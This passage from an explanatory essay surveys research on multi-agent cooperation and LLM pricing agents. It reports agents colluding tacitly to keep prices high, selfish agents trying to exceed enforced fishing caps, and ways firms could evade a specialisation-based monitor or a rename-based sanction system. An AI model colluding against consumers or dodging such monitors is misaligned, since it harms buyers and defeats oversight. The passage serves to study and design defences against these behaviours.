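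| **Reputation, with partners' own histories** | 32% | Not tested |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, and selection removed it. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated. Only the models' shares of the population changed during the simulation. The models didn't learn, so the last column doesn't show what a model trained to exploit these mechanisms would do.

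The reputation results differ most from the theory. The theorem's proof needs the fuller histories so that an agent can distinguish a partner who defected for no reason from one who was punishing a defector. Yet the models cooperated less when they had these histories. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the extra detail may have become clutter. He also stresses that the experiment ranks particular versions of the mechanisms, and that reputation might do better if agents could first agree on how to judge one another's records.

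Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. But payoffs can be unequal even when the average is high. In this game, each player gets 1.5 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's average is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

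### States that a contract can't tell apart

Tewolde and colleagues' contracts could attach a payment to every move that mattered. Huang and colleagues study contracts that can't, drawing on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that people can't write a clause for every circumstance or prove every fact to a court.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, its maximum. After the month's fishing, the remaining fish multiply by 1.5 in a poor month or 2.5 in a good one. The fishers can take 33 tons in a poor month and 60 in a good month, and the lake will refill. If their contract can't refer to the growth rate, it has to set one limit for both. A limit of 33 wastes 27 tons in a good month, and a limit of 60 leaves the lake at 60 tons after a poor one.

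Huang and colleagues call each possible set of circumstances a state, ω, and group together the states that a contract can't distinguish. *A*\*(ω) is the set of joint actions that give the highest total payoff in state ω. A group of states is "incontractible" if no single joint action is in *A*\*(ω) for every state in the group.

They then measure what a mechanism *M* loses. Let *W*\*(ω) be the highest possible total payoff in state ω, and *W*ₘ(ω) the total in the best Nash equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under *M*. The cooperation gap is the average difference:

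Δ(*M*) = E[*W*\*(ω) − *W*ₘ(ω)].

Their main theorem states that Δ(*M*) is above zero for every available mechanism. No choice of fines, rewards or restrictions can remove the loss.

The theorem assumes strict incontractibility, which means that under every available mechanism there is some chance of a state in which none of the best joint actions is a Nash equilibrium. In such a state, even the best equilibrium gives less than the highest possible total payoff. No equilibrium in another state can exceed that state's highest total and make up the shortfall, so the average loss is positive. The proof has no other steps, and the assumption comes close to stating the conclusion.

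Incontractible states alone aren't enough to create a gap. Suppose two agents should hold a fair indoors if it rains and outdoors if it doesn't, and their contract can't mention the weather. No joint action is best in both states, but the contract can fine both agents heavily if they go to different places. Going indoors together and going outdoors together are then both equilibria, and agents who can see the weather can choose the right one. Huang and colleagues measure the gap from the best equilibrium, so here it is zero.

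Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if contracts can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider complete contracts unrealistic. They also discuss an objection by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued that people who can't describe future events may still be able to write a contract in terms of the payoffs those events will bring. That argument requires people to forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, and other economists have questioned whether people can.

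Two narrower results in the paper are more informative because they identify conditions under which the assumption holds. Both concern dilemmas in which defecting is dominant. In the first, some defection leaves the same evidence as the best behaviour. The contract must therefore pay the agent the same amount either way, so even an unlimited payment can't discourage that defection. In the second, the defection is detectable, but the temptation is larger than the biggest penalty the contract can impose, as when the fine in the first section is set too low.

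### Effort that the program can't see

Huang and colleagues built games in which contracts cover only part of what the agents do. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect and, separately, whether to put in high or low effort. They negotiate for up to five turns, and a language model turns any agreement into a short program. The program can fine an agent, move payoff from one agent to the other, or replace a defection with cooperation, but it can't detect or change either agent's effort.

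The table below applies the researchers' payoff formulas to round numbers. It shows the payoffs that remain in one such game after a program replaces every defection with cooperation.

| | B makes a high effort | B makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes a high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A makes a low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Each agent would rather slack if the other works hard. If the other slacks, an agent gets 7 by working hard and 6 by slacking. In the best equilibrium, one works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 19, which is only 1 less than the best possible total. But the agents may disagree about who gets to slack, and if both do, the total falls to 12.

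Huang and colleagues told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort and enforced contracts, the group-minded agents reached the best joint outcome 60 percentage points more often than the selfish ones. In the ordinary version, where effort plays no part, the difference was 16 points, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that hidden effort caused most of the 60-point gap.

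The 60-point figure counts only games that reached the exact best outcome, so an outcome worth 19 out of 20 would count as a failure. The selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of the payoff that group-minded agents earned with no contract.

The study also included agents with neither instruction. These are the percentages of games with hidden effort that reached the best outcome, averaged over five models:

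| | Selfish agents | No instruction | Group-minded agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| **Contract without enforcement** | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| **Contract enforced by a program** | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

The results in the middle column weaken the claim in the paper's title. Agents with a contract but no instruction about whose payoff to pursue usually made a high effort, even though nobody could check this, and enforcement made almost no difference. This may be partly because an example prompt for the unenforced contracts included an instruction to honour the commitment. Enforcement made a large difference when agents were deliberately selfish, as a designer should expect some to be.

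### Fishing under an enforced cap

Huang and colleagues also ran a fishing simulation. Five agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish for up to twelve months. In the simplest version, the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month, for a combined 600 tons over the year. They discuss rules monthly and adopt any that gets three of the five votes.

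When a program enforced the rules, it could reduce any catch above the agreed cap to the cap. An agent could ask for more but couldn't get it, so defection was impossible in the sense that a forbidden move had no effect. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the cap in 28.2% of rounds, compared with 38.7% when nobody enforced the contract. These attempts didn't harm the lake, but they show that the contract hadn't changed what the agents wanted, so the agents would probably have used any loophole.

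Some of the restraint may come from telling agents that a rule will be enforced. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast the same cap of 3 tons and changed only what they told it about enforcement. It tried to exceed the cap in 51% of its decisions when told that the rule would be enforced, and in 85% when told that it wouldn't.

Enforcement also held agents to badly written rules. One group of GPT-4o agents limited everyone to 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons. Agents often kept such emergency limits after the danger had passed, and renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. In the simplest version of the lake, enforced contracts reduced the total catch by about 28 tons compared with no contract, while unenforced contracts raised it by about 32 tons.

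### Agents that care about the group

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to change what the agents want. A "prosocial" agent *i* maximises

*u*ᵢ + λ*W*,

where *u*ᵢ is its own payoff, *W* is the group's total and λ is the weight it gives to that total. In the table of efforts, an agent with a hard-working partner gains 2 by slacking and costs the group 1. It will therefore work hard only if λ is at least 2. Because of the way the researchers set the payoffs, the threshold is the same in all their hidden-effort games. From the models' choices in ordinary games without contracts, they estimated that λ was close to zero for four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4o, at about 4 or more.

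Caring about the group helps only if the agents know what is best for it. At the lake, even generous agents will sometimes catch the wrong amount if they can't predict the growth rate. Huang and colleagues' proof that prosocial agents can close the gap assumes that the agents have the necessary information.

The experiments made agents prosocial through a line in the prompt. Selfish fishing agents read that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, their reward would be 10, while prosocial agents read that it would be 50. Piper objected that honour doesn't solve the gunners' dilemma, because giving the gunners new motives removes the dilemma instead. The same objection applies here, since an agent whose reward is the group's catch has no reason to overfish. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the lake last about four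 months longer, but this mainly shows that the models followed their instructions.

The remedy is also vulnerable to any agent that doesn't adopt it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make the whole system collapse. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 40, then recovers to 80. After another month like that, it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents want to take next.

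The other four can save the lake by cutting their catches to 7.5 tons each. The group then still takes 50 tons a month, the most the lake can sustain, and the selfish agent takes 20 of them. If the four care only about the group's total, they have no reason to object. Being willing to punish the selfish agent would protect them better, but punishing it might reduce the total.

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for prosociality before working together, much as players do in program equilibrium. But a prompt is easy to replace after an inspection. Tewolde argues that an open system can't assume that every agent has the same moral instructions, or that those instructions will hold under stronger pressure to earn more. He prefers mechanisms that work for selfish agents. Such mechanisms are limited in the hidden-effort games, however, because they can't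 reward effort they can't observe.

Owners also have to want prosocial agents. If a selfish agent earns more for its owner when it meets a prosocial one, the owners face their own dilemma before their agents meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that designers should intervene at this earlier stage. In one of their examples, two firms send agents to negotiate a contract, and the second firm can equip its agent with a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium the second firm uses the tool, and each firm gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first firm gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85.

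The second firm loses only 0.05 by giving up the tool, so a fee of 0.06 for using it would work as well as the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat a ban as the extreme case of a fee. But as with the fine in the first section, a large enough bribe would make using the tool worthwhile despite the fee. Here, just over 0.01 would be enough.

Prosocial agents can still harm people outside their group. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can amount to collusion when the agents disregard everyone else. For example, instructing the agents of two competing shops to maximise their total payoff would mean instructing them to act as a cartel.

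## Language-model agents as competing sellers

The agents of two competing shops may form a cartel even if nobody tells them to maximise their combined payoff. In this setting, as under antitrust law, the sellers' cooperation with each other counts as defection. The stamp dealers needed a private auction and quarterly payments to keep their ring together, but tacit collusion requires neither. Sellers who face each other every day can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

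### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs either of them $6 to buy in. Every morning they post prices in whole dollars. A hundred customers a day go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match, and none will pay more than $10. These are some of the possible daily profits, with A's first:

| | B charges $10 | B charges $9 | B charges $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
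| **A charges $10** | $200, $200 | $0, $300 | $0, $100 |
| **A charges $9** | $300, $0 | $150, $150 | $0, $100 |
| **A charges $7** | $100, $0 | $100, $0 | $50, $50 |

On any single day, a shop does better by undercutting a rival that charges $10. Once both charge $7, neither can gain by changing its price, because a higher price attracts no customers and a price of $6 earns nothing.

Suppose each shop plans to charge $10 until the other charges less, and $7 from then on. A shop that drops to $9 earns $100 more that day but $150 less on every later day. Undercutting therefore pays only if the chance of trading another day is below 40%.

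Neither shop has promised anything. B can learn A's plan by cutting its price once and seeing what happens. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Because these shops have none, a court that banned every agreement between them wouldn't change either price. The court could instead ban responses to a rival's price, but then a shop couldn't match a price cut, which is one of the ways competition lowers prices.

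Charging $7 every day is an equilibrium too, so the theory doesn't predict which price the shops will reach, and researchers have had to find out by experiment. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs in a simulated market raised prices on their own and punished price cuts before returning to the high price. Sara Fish and colleagues later got similar results with language models, though small changes in the prompt's wording affected how much the models colluded. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) studies "autonomous algorithmic collusion", which means high prices that AI systems produce although nobody designed them to collude. Lee cites some evidence from real markets too, in a study of German petrol stations where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

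### When the sellers use different models

In most of these experiments, every seller ran the same program. Lee put four sellers in each market and mixed Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. These were the companies' cheapest models, and Lee kept their step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently. Lee prompted the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention undercutting or coordination. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could see everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds.

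In this market, competing sellers would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. A cartel would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08, so cheating on the cartel is tempting. Lee's collusion index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel's. These are some of the averages over 20 runs of 200 rounds, measured in the last 50 rounds:

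| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| **Four Gemini** | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| **Four GPT** | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| **One of each** | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The index for GPT is negative because in most runs its sellers' prices drifted so far above the cartel price that they lost customers, not because the sellers competed. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs also got stuck at a price of 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

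Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Collusion averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the uniform ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, above every other model's average, and prices then fell for about 30 rounds before most sellers stopped adjusting. Markets with higher opening prices tended to end with higher prices.

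Retaliation seems to have mattered less than it does in the example of the two shops. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices just over half the time. After that, Gemini sellers did so 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers profited from this in the markets they shared with Gemini sellers, where they charged 1.79 on average, compared with 1.85 for Gemini, and earned more than the Gemini sellers did. A seller programmed to look for such opportunities might have broken these cartels, or at least taken most of their profit.

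Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents also colluded. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the research, reports that agents in the pricing experiment colluded through public signals, without communicating directly, and that agents built on the same model tend to make the same decisions. This similarity might help them settle on a shared price, but Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers colluded more on average with each other than with copies of themselves. Gemini's habit of opening at 3.00 illustrates Anthropic's warning that quirks which look harmless in one agent may add up to bad results for a whole system.

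### Prohibitions and fines

*Institutional AI* compares two ways of stopping collusion, a written prohibition and a system of fines. Its sellers are two firms that choose how much to produce of two products, A and B, instead of what to charge. One firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The price of each product starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it on sale.

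If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could then earn another $200 by also making 20 units of its rival's product, so dividing the market this way depends on both firms holding back, as the shops' $10 price does.

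The researchers sorted runs into tiers by how far the firms' specialisation exceeded the competitive level. For the costs above, the thresholds work out as follows:

| Tier | Share of a firm's output in one product | Share of a product made by one firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive level** | 64% | 64% |
| **Moderate** | Over 67% | Over 74% |
| **Strong** | Over 74% | Over 89% |
| **Severe** | Over 84% | Over 98% |

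Crossing either threshold counts as strong or severe, and so do somewhat lower values of both together. Anything between the competitive level and the moderate thresholds is mild.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs in each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompt prohibited them from coordinating quantities, dividing the market or restricting output. The prompt included a warning that someone might be monitoring them, but violations had no consequences.

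In the third condition, a public rule graph listed each status a firm could have, what would change it and what would follow. Two ordinary programs applied it. The Oracle looked for violations and the Controller imposed the sanctions, which it could take only from the published list:

1. Each round, the Oracle checks the firms' output for specialisation, concentration, simultaneous changes and quantities that stay suspiciously similar.
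2. If it finds enough evidence, the Controller issues a warning, which costs nothing.
3. If the problem continues, the Controller fines the firm 35% of its profit for the round. Further violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%, and the minimum fine is $200.
4. If the firms persist, the Controller can suspend one of them for a few rounds, during which it produces nothing.
5. Warnings expire, and two good rounds in a row earn a credit that a firm can use to reduce its fine by one level.

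Before every decision, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's, with advice to diversify. The results were:

| Tier | No rules | Written prohibition | Rule graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| **Moderate** | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| **Strong** | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| **Severe** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition reduced severe collusion from 45 runs to 40, a change too small to mean much. Its effect also varied between models. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 in markets with two Grok-4 Fast firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 in markets with two GPT-5 Mini firms. With sanctions, the average fell in all six combinations of models, and only five runs had severe collusion.

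This result is about enforcement, because the Controller never rewrites the quantities an agent chooses. A firm can keep dividing the market and pay the fines. The only regimentation is suspension, which forces a firm's output to zero, but the Controller used it only 12 times, compared with 303 warnings and 427 fines. It imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms didn't simply compete from the start to avoid sanctions.

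The researchers give a condition for deterrence,

*pS* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of the sanction and *G* is what a firm gains by colluding. In the example, dividing the market brings each firm an extra $356 a round, and a 35% fine on $1,800 is $630. The fine therefore deters a firm only if it follows at least 56% of the time. At the 100% rate, 20% is enough.

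### Collusion that the tiers miss

The tiers measure specialisation, but firms can keep prices high without specialising. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each product. The total supply of each is still 60, so the prices are $70, the same as when the firms divide the market. Each firm earns $1,500, more than it would by competing. But neither firm specialises, so the run would count as having no evidence of collusion. The Oracle might detect that the two firms' quantities were the same for several rounds, but the firms could avoid this by varying them a little.

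The notices also advised firms to change the behavior that the tiers measure, so a firm that followed the advice to diversify would lower its tier whether or not customers paid less. The firms' total profit was 16% lower with sanctions than without rules, but the fines account for some of that difference. Comparing sanctions with the written prohibition also cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of specific advice repeated every round, because the prohibition included neither.

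A real regulator would have a harder job than the Oracle, because the researchers chose the costs and the demand and could therefore calculate what competition would look like. A real firm may specialise because it is good at making something, and a regulator that doesn't know the firm's costs may fine it for specialising. The simulated firms also couldn't send each other messages or money, and no new firm could enter the market. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and they want to test the system with more firms and with communication.

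### Changing the market

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, survey the measures authorities use against cartels and consider how to adapt them to AI agents. Besides sanctions, they discuss designing markets to make collusion harder to sustain.

One way to make collusion harder is to have sellers make sealed offers, as in the auctions where bidding rings are less stable, or to delay information about what rivals charged. Suppose the two shops learn each other's prices only after five days. A shop that drops to $9 then earns the extra $100 a day for five days before its rival retaliates. Undercutting is profitable unless the chance of trading on each following day is at least 83%, compared with 40% without the delay. The high price is therefore less stable, but shops that expect to trade for years can still sustain it.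 A shop would also notice that its customers had disappeared before it learned its rival's price, and it is hard to hide prices from rivals when customers need to see them.

New sellers also make a high price harder to sustain. With four shops instead of two, each earns $100 a day at a price of $10 and $25 at $7, while an undercutter still earns $300. The high price now holds only if the chance of another day is at least 73%. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the French mobile phone market, where three companies had avoided offering cheap plans. When a fourth entered in 2012, the three launched low-cost brands to keep their customers.

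Restricting communication is less promising against tacit collusion, since Lee's agents colluded without sending messages. It can still remove some signals. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they hadn't committed to, because rivals could learn from the announcements what to charge. But AI agents may find other channels, such as the timing or order of their actions. Bidders for radio licences, for example, signalled to each other through the last three digits of their bids. Limits on communication can also prevent useful cooperation and make it harder for an agent to report a cartel.

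Idowu and colleagues also recommend using models from different developers and cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. Lee's results give less reason to rely on mixing models, as do those in *Institutional AI*, where pairs of different models reached about the same tiers as pairs of identical ones.

Another proposal, by Banerjee, reduces the risk of cutting prices first. If seller A drops its price to $9 and seller B retaliates with $7, the platform compensates A for some of its lost income. A then has less to fear from retaliation, and B has a reason to cut its price before A does. If the rule works, sellers compete from the start and the platform never has to pay. However, agents might learn to collude by taking turns cutting prices to collect the compensation.

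### Whom to punish

To impose a fine, a regulator must decide who is responsible. Investigators of a human cartel can look for the people who made the decisions, but Idowu and colleagues note that it is very hard to trace an AI agent's collusion to a particular part of its network or training. Similar prices may also come from similar training data rather than from any response to rivals. In Lee's markets, Gemini sellers did the most to raise the price but earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers they were paired with, so a regulator looking for the price leader would accuse a different firm than one looking for the firm that earned the most.

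A developer can also escape an agent's record by changing the agent slightly and giving it a new name, such as releasing "Model A.1" after a platform bans "Model A". Under the rule graph in *Institutional AI*, the first sanction is a warning with no fine, so a firm that could return under a new name after each warning would never pay one. The platform could hold the owner responsible instead of the agent if it knows who the owner is. Idowu and colleagues worry that this may be unfair when the owner never programmed the agent to collude, though it would give owners a reason to check what their agents do.

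The designer also has to decide which cooperation to forbid, because a platform that punished all coordination would lose the useful kinds too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, which 冷眸 describes, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in software. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group produced about four times as much text and searched more of the code, so these totals aren't a fair measure of efficiency, but the two methods mostly found different flaws.

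### One seller that doesn't collude

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a market in which AI agents set most of the prices but one seller sets its own. In their model, *N* sellers with no costs offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1. The cheapest seller makes the sale, and sellers tied for the lowest price share it. The AI agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. The independent seller follows a no-regret strategy, which means that over time it earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices.

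Suppose ten AI agents each charge 1 and earn 0.1 per round. One agent then switches to a no-regret strategy while the others keep theirs.

1. Because the agents' strategies were an equilibrium, no change of strategy can raise a seller's average profit above 0.1. The others' threats of retaliation must ensure this.
2. The no-regret seller does about as well as any fixed price would have done, so no fixed price would have earned it more than about 0.1 either.
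3. A fixed price of 0.5 makes the sale whenever every rival charges more than 0.5. If that happened in more than 20% of rounds, it would earn more than 0.1. So in at least 80% of rounds, some rival must charge 0.5 or less.
4. The same reasoning applies to every other price. Adding up the limits shows that the rivals' lowest price averages at most 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 0.33.

The threats that held the cartel together therefore lower the price. For *N* sellers with equal profits, the limit is (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, which is about 0.06 with 100 sellers. Collina and colleagues prove a limit of the same order whenever the seller who switches earned no more than the median seller.

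With only two sellers, the formula gives 0.85, so the price may hardly fall. The price may also stay high if the independent seller was the top earner. If that seller was already making nearly every sale at a price close to 1, the others' threats didn't have to hold its profit down, and the first step of the argument no longer limits the price.

The result also fails if the AI agents can adapt to the independent seller. They then don't need to carry out their old threats, and new equilibria exist in which the price stays close to 1 no matter how many sellers there are. Lee's Gemini sellers behaved somewhat like this when they kept their prices high and let DeepSeek undercut them.

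Several independent sellers keep prices down much more effectively. If *M* of them follow no-regret strategies, the average price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), whatever the other sellers do. This bound is 0.74 with two independent sellers and 0.09 with five. The exact figures assume that the cheapest seller takes every customer, whereas in Lee's market the products differ and a more expensive seller keeps some.

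Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators might check whether less profitable sellers, not just the most profitable ones, follow no-regret strategies. Such sellers may need a reason other than profit to stay independent. In the example with ten sellers, the one who leaves the cartel earns at most 0.1 a round, no more than before, so even a small side payment could persuade it to return.

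## Inspectors who can be bribed

The program that fined the AI sellers in *Institutional AI* had nothing to gain by hiding what it found. Most inspectors can gain by staying silent, because anyone who benefits from their silence can share the benefit with them. Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians then becomes partly a question of how much an inspector gives up by reporting honestly.

### The supervisor and the faulty parts

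*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal article 1986) describes three-level organisations made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In the main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. A supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, but he can understate the number.

If the supervisor and the worker can't pay each other secretly, the owner's problem is easy. She pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so he gains nothing by lying, and she pays the worker less when the report is bad.

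Secret payments can make the supervisor useless. Suppose he and the worker agree before the work starts to share whatever the owner pays them. If she pays the pair less for a bad report, she will never get one. If she pays them more for a bad report, she gives them a reason to make faulty parts. If she pays them the same either way, the worker has no reason to be careful.

Tirole notes some exceptions. If the owner later observes something that depends on the quality of the parts, she can tie the supervisor's pay to it. If her eventual profit is easy to measure and the supervisor doesn't mind risk, she can sell him the profit for a fixed sum, much as Che and Kim's designer sells the firm to the bidders, though few supervisors could bear that much risk.

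Inspectors are usually bribed with favours rather than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly. Managers there found it very hard to get information from foremen, who mostly sided with their workers.

### What the supervisor must be paid

Paying a supervisor to report honestly is easier if he finds hard evidence, which he can hide but not forge, and any bribe comes after he has found it. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies this case with an agency that may find proof that a regulated firm's costs are low. Congress would use the proof to cut the firm's profit, so the firm wants the agency to hide it.

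Suppose the worker would lose 10 if the supervisor reported him. He will therefore spend up to 10 to suppress the report. But some of that may be lost on the way, because a secret payment carries legal risks, and a favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker. If the worker has to spend 1 + λ to give the supervisor a benefit worth 1, the largest bribe is worth 10/(1 + λ). For a stake of *S*, the reward *R* for reporting must therefore satisfy

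*R* ≥ *S*/(1 + λ).

If none of the bribe is lost on its way to the supervisor, the owner has to pay him a reward of 10. If the worker must spend 1.25 for every 1 the supervisor receives, the reward only has to be 8. The owner pays it on top of the supervisor's wage, and only when he reports a violation. If he finds a violation in a fifth of his inspections, the rewards average 1.6 per inspection.

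The supervisor can still hide the evidence, so the reward works only while it exceeds the best bribe. If the worker's stake rises to 15, he can offer a bribe worth 12, and a reward of 8 is no longer enough. The same happens if someone else who would suffer from the report adds to the bribe.

Raising the worker's penalty is the usual way to strengthen deterrence, but it makes this problem worse. Kofman and Lawarrée point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) that a manager who faces a heavier punishment can offer his auditor a larger bribe. If the owner raises the worker's penalty from 10 to 100, she also has to raise the supervisor's reward from 8 to 80.

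She could instead lower the penalty to 5 and the reward to 4, but the worker would have less reason to be careful. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should make a similar trade by weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs, because this reduces the profit an efficient firm makes by hiding its efficiency.

Only people who gain from an inspector's silence affect how much the inspector must be paid to stay honest. In Laffont and Tirole's model, consumers want the agency to report the truth, so they have no reason to bribe it. Neighbours who dislike the firm's pollution may want the agency to hide proof that costs are high, because Congress sets a lower output when it is unsure of the costs. Congress must then reward the agency for reporting high costs as well.

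### Tolerating some bribery

Paying every supervisor to be honest is wasteful if most of them would be honest anyway. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) considers a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. She has to reward both kinds to deter bribery, because otherwise the dishonest ones weaken deterrence.

Suppose a suppressed report costs the owner 20, including the harm from workers who become careless because they might escape punishment. If 70% of supervisors are honest without a reward, she loses 6 on average (30% of 20) for each violation they find. This is less than the reward of 8, so she is better off tolerating some bribery. If only half are honest, she loses 10 and should pay the reward. The two choices cost the same when 60% are honest.

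A reward for reporting violations can also tempt a supervisor to extort a careful worker by threatening a false report. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, find that a principal who fears this may do best to allow bribery, but never extortion. Extortion is worse for incentives because it punishes the worker for behaving well.

Taxes also cost the economy more than they raise, by about 30 cents per dollar in the United States according to Laffont and Tirole. If an interest group could pay the agency at a lower extra cost, it might be best to let bribes replace part of the agency's tax-funded pay. Laffont and Tirole think this unlikely in developed economies.

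The owner could also hire a second supervisor. To avoid an endless chain of guards, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) put the two supervisors in a prisoner's dilemma, so that they police each other. For example, suppose the worker offers the two supervisors 4 each to keep quiet. If only one of them reports him, the owner fines the silent one 6 and gives the money to the other:

| | B keeps quiet | B reports |
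|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | 4, 4 | −6, 6 |
| **A reports** | 6, −6 | 0, 0 |

Reporting is the dominant strategy for each supervisor, and the owner pays only a second wage, with no rewards. But the supervisors can escape their dilemma as the colluding sellers in the first section did. If they privately agree that a lone reporter will pay the other 7, keeping quiet becomes the dominant strategy.

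### Secret hands

Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026), in *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, make a corrupt deal hard to reach by giving each side private information. In their example, Dave wants to build a hotel that would earn him £10m. A regulator hires Anne to look for evidence that it would harm wildlife. The regulator could promise Anne £10.1m for any evidence, which is more than Dave could profitably offer her to destroy it. Stapenhurst and Clausen's mechanism, which they compare to poker, costs half as much:

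1. The regulator privately sends Anne and Dave a random number each between 0 and 1. These are their "hands". She also draws a third random number, the handicap, and keeps it hidden.
2. If Anne reports no evidence, the regulator approves the hotel and pays no prizes.
3. If Anne reports evidence or Dave withdraws his application, the regulator refuses permission and reveals all three numbers.
4. She multiplies the higher hand by the handicap. If the result is at least as large as the lower hand, the player with the higher hand wins £10.1m. Otherwise nobody wins.

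With hands of 0.8 and 0.3 and a handicap of 0.5, the higher hand becomes 0.4 and wins. With a handicap of 0.3, it becomes 0.24 and nobody wins. On average, someone wins half the time, so the regulator expects to pay £5.05m when Anne has evidence.

A simpler version, in which the handicap is always 0.5, shows why bribes fail. Suppose Dave offers to split the £10m equally with Anne. If her hand is 1, she wins the prize whenever his is 0.5 or less. That happens half the time, so reporting is worth £5.05m to her on average and she refuses the £5m. She also refuses with any other hand above 0.99, and so does Dave.

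A deal is now possible only if both hands are 0.99 or less. If Anne's hand is exactly 0.99, no one willing to deal can have a better one. Against these opponents she again wins half the time, so she refuses too. The same reasoning lowers the cut-off to about 0.98, then 0.97, and after a hundred rounds to about 0.37. The cut-off keeps falling until no player would accept a deal with any hand.

Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, in which buyers suspect that any car for sale is bad. Here, Dave's willingness to make a deal suggests that he has a weak hand, so Anne is more likely to win if she reports him.

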